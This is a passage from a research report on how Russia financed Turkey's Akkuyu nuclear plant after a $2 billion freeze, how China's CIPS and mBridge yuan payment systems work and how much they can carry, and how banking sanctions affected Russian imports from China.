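Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, is building four 1,200-megawatt reactors at Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. Under a 2010 agreement between the two governments, Rosatom builds, owns and operates the plant through Akkuyu Nükleer, a project company registered in Ankara. Rosatom must also finance the plant, which will cost an estimated $24–25 billion according to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw. It recovers its costs by selling electricity to Turkey, so until the first reactor runs, most of the money for wages, concrete and equipment has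 to come from Russia.

### Who lent the money and where it stopped

The fullest public account is a Wall Street Journal investigation from February 2025, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The investigation relies on unnamed people familiar with the case. Prosecutors had drafted a court complaint but had not filed it, so no judge had tested the allegations.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves, and Washington barred American banks from dealing with it. According to the Journal, Russia and Turkey then agreed that Gazprombank, the banking arm of Russia's state gas company, would lend the plant about $9 billion. Under the sanctions rules, American banks could still handle energy payments for Gazprombank and for Rosatom, the plant's builder, because Western governments wanted to keep fuel markets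 working.

In the summer of 2022 Gazprombank sent $3 billion through Citigroup to the plant's account at Ziraat, Turkey's largest bank, which is state-owned. A little more than $2 billion followed through JPMorgan, and both sums arrived. By then the Justice Department had noticed the transfers, and US officials contacted JPMorgan to block the next $2 billion. If the loan was for $9 billion, roughly another $2 billion was never sent.

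Investigators believed that Russia's central bank had secretly funded the loan, and that building reactors was only one of the loan's purposes. The plant would hold dollars at Ziraat and transfer some to Russian companies with accounts there. Ziraat could make those transfers on its own books, like the Singapore bank in the earlier example, so American banks would see the dollars only once, on their way into Turkey. Turkey would benefit too, because its central bank was borrowing dollars from commercial banks to support the lira.

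Rosatom maintains that all the money that reached Turkey was spent on the project, its contractors and other obligations there, and that the $2 billion was "unjustly withheld". But if the central bank funded the loan, American banks would have been forbidden to transfer the money, even if every dollar went into the reactors.

### The legal ground

The Journal does not name the legal order behind the freeze. The most likely basis is the ban on dealing with the Bank of Russia. Once JPMorgan had reason to think the money came from that bank, it could not lawfully send it on to Turkey, and arguably could not send it back. Neither JPMorgan nor Citigroup was a target of the investigation.

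In 2024 prosecutors prepared to go further by filing a civil forfeiture complaint, a lawsuit against property that makes the government its owner if it wins. They planned to argue that the $2 billion was the proceeds of sanctions evasion, money laundering and bank fraud. The fraud claim resembles the one against Huawei, in which a bank also allegedly cleared dollars without knowing whose business it was serving. Filing such a complaint doesn't prove its claims. When the Justice Department sought to keep a seized oil tanker in another case, it called its complaint "merely an allegation" and noted that the government bears the burden of proof, in an announcement reproduced in Iran Watch's *United States Seeks Forfeiture of Oil Tanker and 1.8M Barrels of Crude*.

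The Biden White House told the department not to proceed. It feared that a complaint implicating Turkey would damage cooperation on prisoner exchanges, counterterrorism, Syria and the war in Gaza. Investigators suspected that İbrahim Kalın, now the head of Turkish intelligence, had been involved in the payments. Former prosecutors told the Journal that such requests are rare. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tough sanctions, notes that the administration never formally seized the money (FDD 2025).

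The $2 billion stayed frozen at JPMorgan after the lawsuit was shelved, and the government could keep it there without proving its case. Russia could apply for a licence or go to court, but either step would invite questions about where the money came from.

### Why a long construction contract is exposed

A power plant takes years to build, and the owner usually pays the builder in stages, with an advance at signing and further instalments as the work reaches agreed points. A bank or a government can intervene at each payment. An oil trader, by contrast, can pay for a cargo once and use another bank for the next one.

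Suppose a bank stops any given payment with probability *q*, and a contract has *n* payments. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one payment stops is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each payment has an independent 1 per cent risk of being stopped, the chance that at least one of 60 monthly payments is stopped is about 45 per cent. Real payments aren't independent, because a bank that has cleared twenty invoices may clear the next one almost automatically, while a bank that stops one will probably examine the rest closely.

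Paying in stages also limits the loss from a freeze. For example, a buyer might pay for a $600 million turbine hall in 60 instalments of $10 million. If a bank freezes the twentieth, the buyer still has the remaining $400 million. But the hall is only about a third built and can't generate electricity, and the contractor must decide whether to keep working unpaid. At Akkuyu the frozen sum was about 8 per cent of the plant's estimated cost.

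The rules can also change between instalments, so whether Gazprombank could lawfully pay for Akkuyu in dollars depended on when it sent the money. OFAC put the bank on the SDN List on 21 November 2024, more than two years after the first transfers. A US licence later allowed payments through Gazprombank and other Russian banks, including the central bank, for civil nuclear projects begun before that date. The licence ran until 18 June 2026, according to Censor.NET's *США тимчасово зняли санкції з російських банків, пов’язаних із цивільною ядерною енергетикою*.

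Parties other than the lender also need a working bank. Rosatom was not under Western sanctions when the American Nuclear Society's *Russian sanctions delay nuclear plant in Turkey* described its payment troubles, but some of its subsidiaries were. According to Regnum's *Выход из кольца*, a Russian commentary, Turkish banks feared US secondary sanctions and made payments linked to Russia as difficult as possible, which slowed settlement with thousands of local subcontractors.

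| Party | At Akkuyu | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Gazprombank, Moscow | JPMorgan held $2bn of its loan; OFAC listed it in November 2024 |
| Owner | Akkuyu Nükleer, Ankara | The $2bn never reached its account |
| Builder | Rosatom and its subsidiaries | Sanctions covered some subsidiaries, including the reactor builder Atomstroyexport |
| Subcontractors | Mostly Turkish firms | Turkish banks slowed their payments |
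| Equipment maker | Siemens Energy, Germany | It withheld equipment the project had paid for |

### How Russia kept paying

Russia does not seem to have recovered the $2 billion. In January 2026, while the nuclear licence was in force, Russia's chargé d'affaires in Ankara, Alexey Ivanov, still hoped JPMorgan would release the money, according to TASS's *Russia hopes JP Morgan will unfreeze funds for Akkuyu NPP*. That September, Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear energy adviser, still counted the frozen money among the project's problems, as reported in Yeni Akit's *Rusya duyurdu* (2026).

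Work on the plant continued after Washington stopped the transfer, largely because the owner was a state corporation whose government was willing to pay again. In December 2025 Turkey's energy minister, Alparslan Bayraktar, announced $9 billion of new Russian financing and expected the project to use $4–5 billion of it in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). The new financing was more than four times the frozen sum. A private company building a data centre with borrowed money might not find a lender willing to replace frozen funds.

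The route the new money took is much less clear. Bayraktar gave the amount in dollars, but a government can value a loan in dollars and pay it in roubles or lira. Regnum's commentary claims that the project relies on agreements between the two governments, settlement in national currencies and clearing channels that Western financial intelligence cannot monitor. This is weak evidence, because the commentary names no bank and no amount. Rosatom's chief executive, Alexei Likhachev, sounded less confident in an interview with Al Jazeera, reported in Interfax's *Лихачев заявил, что санкции мешают "Росатому", но при этом усиливают его позиции*. He said that any large payment was always a "special operation" that needed permissions. He would have had little reason to complain if the alternative channels worked as smoothly as Regnum suggests. Akkuyu is good evidence that a determined state can finance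 a plant after losing $2 billion in New York, but it doesn't show that anyone has built one without dollars.

Rosatom has also been looking for money inside Turkey. It can sell up to 49 per cent of the plant, and in October 2026 Vladimir Putin said that Turkish companies were ready to buy a stake, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Turkish investors ready to take stake in Akkuyu NPP*. A Turkish partner could pay Turkish subcontractors in lira from a local account, so there would be no transfer from Russia to block. As of October, Rosatom had reported progress in the talks but no sale.

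### The missing switchgear

Separately from the freeze, Siemens Energy refused to deliver gas-insulated switchgear, the enclosed switches and circuit breakers that a power station needs to send electricity to the grid. According to Regnum, the project had already paid for the equipment when Siemens Energy withheld it, citing German export restrictions.

In this case the payment had gone through, but the goods were held up over permission to export them, as can happen with AI servers that need a licence. Paying in another currency would therefore not have helped.

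Rosatom turned to China for replacements. Petrov (2026) reports in *Не в одни ворота*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, that Chinese equivalents replaced the Siemens equipment and that the first unit then moved on to commissioning. Likhachev told Al Jazeera that Russia's own factories had supplied some of the replacements. Regnum reports that the change required new engineering calculations, revised design documents and approvals from the Turkish nuclear regulator, and puts the delay at several months.

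### How much of the delay came from the freeze?

Rosatom planned to start the first reactor in 2023, the centenary of the Turkish republic, but the target later moved to 2025 and then to 2026. In June 2026 Likhachev announced that construction of the first unit was complete, according to Vedomosti's *Лихачев* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu NPP’s Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026* (2026) reported that he expected to begin "hot tests" in July and load fuel in the autumn. Hot tests run the plant's equipment under normal operating conditions using outside power instead of nuclear fuel.

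In mid-November Rosatom was still preparing for those tests, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026). The latest schedule, reported in Sputnik's *Akkuyu Nuclear Power Plant Commissioning to Begin in December* (2026), has fuel loading in December and first electricity in January or February 2027. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the project has missed several such dates. If this schedule holds, the first unit will be more than three years late.

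Gorchakov attributes a delay of at least three years to the frozen money and the Siemens replacement together. Ivanov also blamed both, without saying how much delay each had caused. Russian officials have an interest in blaming Western governments for a late project, and some of its problems were unrelated to the freeze. In July 2022, for example, Rosatom dismissed its main Turkish contractor, IC İçtaş, and the two companies did not settle the dispute until September. Reuters blamed the delay on Siemens Energy, according to Energy News Africa's *Turkey Secures $9bn Funding From Russia For Akkuyu Nuclear Plant*.

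Bayraktar expected the project to spend $4–5 billion in 2026. At that rate, the frozen $2 billion would pay for about five or six months of work, which gives a rough estimate of the delay. The actual delay could have been shorter, because the plant had already received more than $5 billion, enough for over a year of work. It could have been longer if the project was spending more slowly at the time, or if, as the investigators believed, part of the earlier money was never meant for construction. Unpaid contractors may also leave, and hiring them back takes time.

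The freeze is a poor explanation for the delay since June 2026. By then Russia had provided the new financing and Rosatom had declared the first unit built, yet the hot tests planned for July had still not begun in mid-November. Hürriyet Daily News' *Rosatom says Akkuyu plant enters final pre-start phase* reports that the other three units are due in stages through 2028. They will need several more years of payments from Russia or a new Turkish partner.

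## CIPS: how China's yuan payment system works and how much it can carry

After JPMorgan held the $2 billion for Akkuyu, the project's Russian backers found other ways to pay but disclosed little about the banks involved. China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is easier to examine because its traffic figures are public. The People's Bank of China (PBOC), the country's central bank, launched CIPS in October 2015 to settle yuan payments between banks in different countries. It is the most obvious route for a buyer who wants to pay for equipment without going through New York.

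Before then, most yuan payments across China's border went through clearing banks that the PBOC appointed in Hong Kong, Singapore, London and a few other cities. These payments were slow and costly, partly because China's domestic system supported only Chinese characters and did not work with SWIFT messages. The Government of Canada's *Beijing creates its own global financial architecture* describes CIPS as a remedy for these problems, but also as a response to Beijing's worry about American sanctions.

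### The server payment in yuan

If the Jakarta company pays the Taipei server maker in yuan, the $100 million becomes 680 million yuan at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

CIPS has two kinds of member. Direct participants hold an account in the system and can send and receive its messages. Indirect participants have no account and pay through a direct participant, much as the Jakarta bank pays dollars through its New York correspondent. If the Jakarta and Taipei banks are both indirect participants, each keeps a yuan account at a direct participant, here called Bank A and Bank B. The payment then goes as follows:

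1. The Jakarta bank takes 680 million yuan off the buyer's deposit and instructs Bank A to pay, usually over SWIFT.
2. Bank A checks the names, debits the Jakarta bank's account and sends the payment to CIPS.
3. CIPS debits Bank A's account in the system and credits Bank B's.
4. Bank B credits the Taipei bank's account and notifies it.
5. The Taipei bank credits the server maker.

Nobody in New York can freeze the money, but Bank A and Bank B can still refuse it.

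The central bank's rules, excerpted by GMT8 Press (2025), give each direct participant a single CIPS account. The account earns no interest, cannot be overdrawn and must end the day at zero. Bank A therefore has to move yuan into its account before it can pay. According to Coinlive, CIPS can settle payments one by one, as Fedwire does, or offset them against each other at set times. Bank A needs the full 680 million if its payment is settled individually, and less if the payment is offset against incoming ones.

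Yuan payments do not always need CIPS. If the Jakarta and Taipei banks both kept accounts at Bank A, it could make the transfer on its own books. Hong Kong also has a yuan settlement system, RMB CHATS, which handled more than three times as much by value as CIPS in 2025, according to Greene (2026), in *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. (Renminbi, or RMB, is the official name of China's currency.)

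CIPS grew from 19 direct and 176 indirect participants at its start to 193 direct and 1,573 indirect at the end of 2025, according to *MNCs drive expansion of China's CIPS* (Zhou, 2026). Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that by the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, and that nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions were using it. These totals include many Chinese banks. Institutions in mainland China make up 35 per cent of the indirect participants, and those elsewhere in Asia another 38 per cent, according to FXC Intelligence, a payments data company.

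### How much still depends on SWIFT

Two direct participants can exchange instructions through CIPS without using SWIFT. But most foreign banks are indirect participants, which communicate with direct participants over SWIFT (Chorzempa (2026), in *Testimony of Martin Chorzempa before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

Kim (2026), in *China's mBridge CBDC Platform Settled $69bn in 18 Months, PBOC Official Says*, writes that CIPS still relies on SWIFT for over 80 per cent of its transactions, but gives no source. Steil, in *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, gives 80 per cent as an estimate for 2022 and adds that the number of direct participants has since grown from 139 in 2024 to 193. Kim's figure is probably this old estimate, and the true share is probably lower by now, though neither source gives a newer one.

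Steil's other evidence is that the yuan's share of payments over SWIFT has fallen while CIPS has kept growing. The share was 4.7 per cent in July 2024 and later fell to about 2.75 per cent, according to Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán*, a Vietnamese report that cites the Peterson Institute. Steil infers that banks have moved their yuan messages to CIPS. That is plausible, but the share may also have fallen partly because yuan business outside China shrank. Greene finds that payments on Hong Kong's yuan system were worth 24 per cent less in March to June 2026 than in the same months of 2024.

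Steil worries that the United States will lose the ability to threaten banks with being cut off from SWIFT. Washington never fully controlled that threat, because SWIFT is subject first to European law. Losing SWIFT data for tracing payments may matter more.

### The 2026 rules

The PBOC revised the CIPS rules in December 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 February 2026. The official reason was that the system had outgrown the old rules, according to Xinhua's *China revises rules for cross-border RMB payment system* (2025). The revision also settled that the money in a CIPS account belongs to the participating bank, not to the company that runs the system.

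A direct participant outside China needs a custodian, a bank that holds its yuan. The new rules also let it choose any qualified direct participant as custodian, which need not be a bank in China. Ju Jiandong, a professor at Tsinghua University quoted by Báo Mới, expects this to make it considerably easier for foreign banks to join.

The rules also provide for paired settlement of yuan and foreign currency. If the Jakarta bank sells $100 million for 680 million yuan, one side would normally pay first and risk getting nothing in return. With paired settlement, both payments go through together or neither does. The dollars still have to come from a bank that has them and move between dollar accounts, so Kumar (2026), in *How China's CIPS could gain from Iran war and challenge dollar grip*, may overstate the change by describing the revision as opening CIPS to other currencies.

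### Would a $10 billion payment fit?

Traffic on CIPS jumped in March 2026, after the war with Iran began, and then fell back. The record day appears to have been 2 April, when CIPS handled 1.223 trillion yuan, according to China Data's *China CIPS Daily Transaction Data* (2026), a copy of the official daily figures. FXC Intelligence and the Shanghai Securities News also put the record in April, but Tedarik Zinciri News (2026), a Turkish supply-chain site, puts it in March.

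At the exchange rate that FXC Intelligence's figures imply, $10 billion is about 68 billion yuan.

| Period in 2026 | Yuan settled per day | $10bn payment as a share |
|---|---|---|
| February | 619bn | 11% |
| March | 920.5bn | 7% |
| May | 674bn | 10% |
| June | 828bn | 8% |
| Record day, 2 April | 1,223bn | 6% |

The daily average rose by about 300 billion yuan between February and March, more than four times the size of this $10 billion payment. The $2 billion frozen at JPMorgan would have been about 2 per cent of an average day's traffic in May. A builder would also rarely pay $10 billion at once. If it paid in forty monthly instalments of $250 million, each would be 1.7 billion yuan, or 0.25 per cent of a day's traffic.

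CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan (about $27.4 trillion) from January to October 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). The PBOC's total for January to July was 120.3 trillion yuan, according to HK01's *人民幣跨境支付系統再擴張 覆蓋全球192個國家及地區*. If the two counts are comparable, traffic averaged about 17 trillion yuan a month from January to July and about 21 trillion from August to October.

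CIPS therefore has the capacity for a single payment of 68 billion yuan, but the payment would be conspicuous. The system handled 5.232 million payments from January to July, averaging 23 million yuan each, so this one would be about 3,000 times the average.

The totals are a weaker measure of trade than they seem. Bond investment makes up 46 per cent of cross-border yuan transactions, according to Goldman Sachs, cited by 凤凰网. Nervous financial markets seem to have caused at least part of the jump in March, since Greene points out that traffic also rose 31 per cent on Hong Kong's dollar system and 26 per cent on its euro system that month. Some commentators linked the jump to Iran and to oil buyers avoiding the dollar. Even in March, CIPS settled only about 6 per cent as much per day as CHIPS did in early 2026.

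### Getting hold of the yuan

CIPS does not lend to its participants, so someone has to supply the 68 billion yuan. According to the PBOC, the main markets outside mainland China held about 1.6 trillion yuan in deposits at the end of March 2025. The payment would take about 4 per cent of those deposits and two-thirds of the 100-billion-yuan facility that supports trade finance in Hong Kong. This would be manageable in instalments, but raising the full sum in one week would be awkward.

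The easiest way to get yuan is to export to China. A government that sells oil or copper to Chinese buyers can ask for yuan and spend them on a data centre. A buyer without such income can borrow from a Chinese bank. *China's Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System* (García Herrero, 2026) shows that Chinese banks' foreign lending in yuan has grown far faster than their foreign lending in dollars, helped by low Chinese interest rates. It describes the yuan abroad as a "closed loop", in which Chinese institutions lend, buy the bonds and clear the payments. A foreign builder that borrows within this loop is likely to be borrowing from a bank that Beijing controls.

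A buyer can also purchase yuan with another currency. In 2025, however, 96 per cent of institutional foreign-exchange trades involving the yuan were against the dollar, according to survey data that Greene cites. If the Jakarta company starts with dollars, the bank that sells it the yuan must receive $100 million. That transfer may go through New York even though the payment for the servers does not. OFAC could then argue that an American bank had helped fund the purchase, as it could when a buyer tops up a dollar account in Hong Kong.

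Official credit is a weak substitute. China has agreed swap lines with nearly 40 foreign counterparties, whose central banks can borrow yuan worth about $600 billion in total, according to Chorzempa. Few have used them, and those that did were mostly short of foreign currency or struggling with debt. In June 2026 the PBOC added a facility that lends yuan against Chinese bonds, but only to official bodies such as central banks and sovereign wealth funds. A private company building a data centre would need a government's backing to use either.

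Greene reports that in March 2026 Russian banks seemed to have too little yuan to meet importers' demand for foreign currency, even though Russia sells China a great deal of oil and gas.

### What the seller does with the yuan

A Chinese transformer factory pays for its steel and wages in yuan, so it has little reason to object to being paid in yuan. Payment in yuan is harder for the Taipei server maker. If it spends 200 million of its 680 million yuan on Chinese components, it still has 480 million to hold or exchange.

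China's capital controls restrict how money enters and leaves the mainland for investment. Foreigners can buy Chinese bonds through approved channels, but Chorzempa notes that Beijing has repeatedly put domestic stability ahead of assuring investors that they can withdraw their money, especially in a crisis. Yuan held in Hong Kong are easier to move, but there is less to invest them in. Greene puts the stock of yuan bonds in Hong Kong at $185 billion in 2025. Foreigners held about $1 trillion of mainland bonds and shares that year, compared with more than $33 trillion of US shares and long-term debt.

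Yields are low too. According to García Herrero, foreign holdings of mainland bonds fell by about 28 per cent from their peak, to 3.2 trillion yuan in June 2026, after eleven months of net selling. Hedging against a fall in the yuan is also harder outside China, because the market for hedging contracts there is thin.

So the server maker would probably exchange most of the yuan quickly. Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of the PBOC, has said that foreign companies tend to buy yuan shortly before they need to pay and avoid holding them for long. If both companies do this, a payment in yuan involves two dollar transactions, because the buyer sells dollars to get yuan and the seller then exchanges the yuan for dollars.

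Exchanging yuan for dollars or euros can be expensive for a seller under sanctions, as Iran's experience shows. The Atlantic Council's *Inside Tehran's toll booth* reports that Chinese payments for Iranian oil stay in controlled accounts and mainly pay for Chinese contractors and imports. Greene cites reports that getting dollars and euros instead has cost Iran as much as 30 to 50 per cent of the oil's market price. A Taiwanese company on no sanctions list would pay an ordinary exchange fee, so the Iranian figure is closer to an upper limit on that company's costs than to a forecast of them.

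Many companies accept yuan. The currency now settles about 30 per cent of China's goods trade, up from 13 per cent in 2019, according to Goldman Sachs. In a Bank of China survey cited by Chorzempa, 57 per cent of Chinese companies' trading partners "mostly" or "fully" accepted yuan in 2024, a slightly smaller share than the year before.

### Who can refuse the payment

A buyer who leaves the dollar system to escape US power over its payments gives the Chinese government similar power. The PBOC supervises CIPS, and the Chinese state regulates the country's banks and owns controlling stakes in many of them. Regulators reportedly told banks in May 2025 to make at least 40 per cent of their trade-facilitation lending in yuan. A government that can give that order can also tell banks to drop a customer. Indian authorities reportedly discouraged the use of yuan in 2023, which Greene connects to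 wider concern about China's economic leverage.

Beijing might well allow payments for an unregulated cluster, particularly if Chinese companies were supplying it. But the buyer would need Beijing to keep allowing them through several years of instalments, and a change of policy halfway through would leave the buyer in much the same position as Akkuyu's owner.

Banks in CIPS may refuse to process a payment even before Beijing objects to it. The original direct participants included the Chinese units of HSBC, Citibank, Deutsche Bank and BNP Paribas, which had pleaded guilty in New York the year before. These banks joined to serve clients who trade with China, but they also have large dollar businesses to protect. In the terms used earlier, their *V* does not shrink when they process a payment in yuan. The same is true of China's biggest banks. Chorzempa notes that Chinese experts tend to advise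 compliance with American sanctions because they see no practical way of leaving the dollar soon. Chinese banks have turned away Russian customers who wanted to pay in yuan, although Chinese rules against foreign sanctions can pressure a bank not to comply with them.

Smaller banks are still an option. Greene reports that payments for Iranian oil often go through mid-sized Chinese banks with few links to the dollar system. Our Jakarta buyer needs only one or two willing banks among the 211 direct participants, as long as its own bank and the seller's bank can both reach them. But banks with little dollar business tend to be small, and a small bank may struggle to lend or assemble 68 billion yuan. It could handle instalments of 1.7 billion yuan much more easily.

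### mBridge

mBridge is a payment platform for central-bank digital currencies, which are electronic money issued directly by a central bank. The central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates developed it with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation in Basel that serves central banks, and Saudi Arabia joined later. On mBridge, a bank in Abu Dhabi can send digital yuan straight to a bank in Shenzhen. The transfer on the shared ledger both instructs and settles the payment, so the banks need neither SWIFT nor a correspondent.

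The BIS left mBridge in late 2024. Kim writes that it cited concerns about sanctions evasion. Chorzempa, referring to a speech by the BIS's then general manager, writes that the BIS said the project had "graduated out" and denied that politics played a part. His account is better sourced on what the BIS said publicly. He adds that Russia was then promoting a separate scheme with a similar name, "BRICS Bridge", as a way around sanctions, which made mBridge more controversial. Politics may still have influenced the decision.

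Information has been scarce since then. By November 2025 mBridge had handled 4,047 transactions worth 387.2 billion yuan, of which 95.3 per cent were in yuan, according to a PBOC official cited by Chorzempa. Chorzempa's testimony compares this with about 1,000 payments a day on CIPS, but that must be a mistake, since FXC Intelligence counts about 36,000. All of mBridge's transactions up to then equalled about a ninth of one day's payments on CIPS by FXC's count, and roughly half a day's by value.

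Another PBOC official said in June 2026 that mBridge had settled close to 500 billion yuan between June 2024 and the end of 2025, and that 49 commercial banks had joined, 21 of them foreign. If both officials counted the same way, the platform handled more than 100 billion yuan in the last weeks of 2025. The difference between their figures could also come from rounding or different definitions.

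A payment of 68 billion yuan would be about 14 per cent of everything mBridge had settled by the end of 2025. It would test mBridge much more than CIPS, although mBridge's average transaction, at about 96 million yuan, was four times the CIPS average. A buyer avoiding sanctions might choose mBridge mainly because fewer outsiders would see the payment. The buyer would still have to obtain yuan, the seller would still have to use them, and every participating bank could still face secondary sanctions. China is also building a second digital-yuan network. According to Xinhua's *26 financial institutions sign on as direct participants with e-CNY Center International* (2026), 26 institutions signed up as direct participants in June 2026. They included the Chinese unit of Standard Chartered, another bank with a great deal of business to lose in New York.

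### Why a small alternative could matter

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that American officials should not be reassured, as they often are, by how small CIPS and mBridge are beside the dollar system. In the paper's model, a dominant country gets its power from threatening to withdraw something that others cannot easily replace. That power grows disproportionately as the country approaches control of the whole supply, so it falls quickly when even a modest alternative appears.

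Maggiori (IMF, 2026) argues that a provider with even a 10 per cent market share could let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. The United States and its allies supply more than 80 to 90 per cent of financial services in many countries, according to the IMF's *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026). At shares that high, a few percentage points make a large difference.

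A simple calculation shows why. Let *s* be the share of a foreign bank's financial services that comes from the American coalition, and let *σ* (sigma) measure how easily the bank can replace one supplier with another. In a standard economic model with constant substitutability, losing the coalition's services multiplies the cost of an equally useful package by

(1 − *s*)<sup>−1/(*σ* − 1)</sup>

With *σ* = 3, an illustrative value, this is one divided by the square root of 1 − *s*. For a bank that spends $10 million a year on such services, the results are:

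| Coalition's share | Cost multiplied by | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | $34.7m |
| 85% | 2.6 | $15.8m |
| 60% | 1.6 | $5.8m |
| 50% | 1.4 | $4.1m |

The threatened loss falls by $18.9 million when the coalition's share drops from 95 to 85 per cent, but by only $1.7 million when the share drops from 60 to 50 per cent.

The extra cost can be used as *V*, the value of US access, in the bank's decision about a customer. Suppose the server buyer would bring in $2 million a year, and the bank estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing US access if it takes the business. At a 95 per cent share, the expected loss is $3.47 million and the bank refuses. At 85 per cent, the expected loss is $1.58 million and the bank accepts, even though the penalty and its probability are the same.

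Russia made a shift of about this size before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, reducing the American coalition's share of its financial services imports from 94 to 84 per cent. SUERF's *Geoeconomic pressure: how governments and firms respond* estimates that this roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia and contributed to the muted effect of the sanctions. The formula above also gives a fall of about half, but that result depends on the chosen value of *σ*.

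Clayton and colleagues argue that frequent coercion encourages other countries to build alternatives, and each bank that joins CIPS makes it more useful to the next. They conclude that a dominant country such as the United States may keep more power by committing to limit its coercion. Ding Shuang, an economist at Standard Chartered quoted by Báo Mới, thinks the steady growth in CIPS participants may matter more than the yearly value of payments, because it means business can move to the system easily when needed.

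In a separate paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger consider why a dominant country might threaten companies instead of their governments. A company weighs only what it would lose by giving in, which may be much less than its compliance is worth to the country making the threat. A bank would lose $2 million a year by giving up the server buyer, while stopping the cluster could be worth far more to Washington. This helps explain why Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger worry about small alternatives, because these give an individual bank somewhere else to go even if its government has not left the dollar system.

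### The case against the theory

The calculation assumes that the alternative does roughly the same job as the services it replaces. Fair Observer's *China's Use of Renminbi and CIPS Challenges US Dollar but Falls Short* (2026) argues that payments can move to CIPS while companies still rely on the dollar for safe assets, hedging and ready cash. If those services are harder to replace, the remaining threat is larger. With *σ* = 2 and a coalition share of 85 per cent, the bank's costs rise to 6.7 times their old level, which is more than they rise in the easier case with a 95 per cent share. At *σ* = 2, reducing the share from 95 to 85 per cent still removes about two-thirds of the extra cost, but the rest could easily deter the bank.

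A more serious problem is that market shares measure who supplies services before the threat, so they make a network of banks that all need dollars look like a much stronger alternative than it is. Suppose Chinese banks supply the other 15 per cent, but two-thirds of that business is with banks that would drop the customer to protect their own dollar accounts. Only 5 per cent would remain after the threat, which puts the bank back in the first row of the table.

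The Russian estimate is also less conclusive than it looks, because it comes from a model of how much harm the coalition could do, and Western governments chose to do less. They let many energy payments continue, as the loans to Akkuyu showed, so the sanctions would probably have been milder than the maximum whatever Russia's share had been.

These objections apply to whole economies, with thousands of companies that need loans, currency trades and somewhere to keep their savings. A cluster builder needs only a source of yuan, suppliers who accept them, and a bank at each end willing to handle perhaps a few dozen payments. National market shares are a poor guide to whether a builder could find all three.

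## Russia's imports from China: yuan payments under secondary sanctions

To pay in yuan, a cluster builder would need a supply of yuan, a seller that accepts them, and a bank at each end willing to handle the payment. Russia earned yuan by selling oil and gas to China, and Chinese factories accepted them, but Russian importers found it harder to keep willing banks.

The goods that Western countries stopped selling to Russia after February 2022 had made up 36 per cent of its prewar imports by value, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Makarin and Nigmatulina, 2025). China became the main alternative supplier, and most trade between the two countries moved into yuan and roubles.

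In 2022 the EU cut ten Russian banks off from SWIFT but did not threaten Chinese banks that kept serving the Russian banks' customers. In December 2023 the US threatened those Chinese banks with secondary sanctions. The effect of the first measure on Russia's imports from China shows whether paying in yuan can make up for a lost SWIFT connection, and the effect of the second shows whether it can protect a bank from secondary sanctions.

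### 2022: ten banks lose SWIFT

The EU cut seven Russian banks, including VTB, off from SWIFT on 12 March 2022, and three more, including Sberbank, the country's largest, on 14 June. Many Western banks also wound down their business in Russia, although their governments generally did not require it.

In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei measured the effects using Russian customs records of individual transactions from 2016 to 2023, obtained from a Chinese data vendor. The paper is a draft, so its estimates may change. The records agree closely with Russia's official trade figures for 2020 and 2021, but poorly cover trade with Kazakhstan and other members of Russia's customs union.

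The records identify the bank behind each transaction only for 2016 and 2017. This matters less than it might, because importers rarely changed banks. Nearly 90 per cent of companies used a single bank for their trade with a given country, and more than 90 per cent still had the same main bank a year later. Jiao and Wei therefore assigned each company the main bank it used in 2017 and followed its trade from January 2020 to December 2023. Their basic equation is

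ln(*imports*) = *A* + *D* + *β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*W* + error

Here *imports* is the value of one product that one bank's customers bought from one country in one month. *A* is the usual level for that bank, product, country and season. *D* captures anything that affected all Russian imports of the product from that country in that month, such as an export ban or a fall in demand. *S*₁ equals 1 for banks in the first round of SWIFT disconnections after they were cut off, *S*₂ is the same for the second round, and *W* equals 1 for Western-owned banks from March 2022. A coefficient *β* means that imports changed by a proportion of *e*<sup>*β*</sup> − 1.

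For example, suppose VTB's customers together imported $10 million of Chinese pumps a month before the war, and so did Alfa-Bank's. Alfa-Bank was in neither SWIFT round. If imports later rose to $12 million for Alfa-Bank's customers and $11.45 million for VTB's, the equation would show a fall of about 4.6 per cent for VTB, even though its customers were buying more than before.

| Russian imports from | First SWIFT round | Second SWIFT round | Western banks' withdrawal |
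|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −24.0% | −42.3% | −46.2% |
| United States | −53.1% | −74.2% | −83.7% |
| China | −4.6% | +9.3% | −34.6% |
| Non-Western countries other than China, India, Turkey and ex-Soviet states | −34.7% | −14.6% | −41.0% |

The first SWIFT round thus reduced exports to Russia from China by only 4.59 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent from the EU and 53.1 per cent from the United States. After the second round, customers of the disconnected banks bought more from China than customers of other banks did. (The draft gives this increase as 8.51 per cent, but its own coefficient implies 9.3.)

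These percentages compare groups of importers, and national totals moved very differently. China's share of Russian imports rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to about half in 2023. Jiao and Wei estimate that the three banking shocks reduced Russia's imports from China by about $6 billion a year, while Western export controls diverted about $22.5 billion a year of trade to Chinese suppliers. The estimates come from separate calculations, but the diversion was much larger.

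### How much the yuan helped

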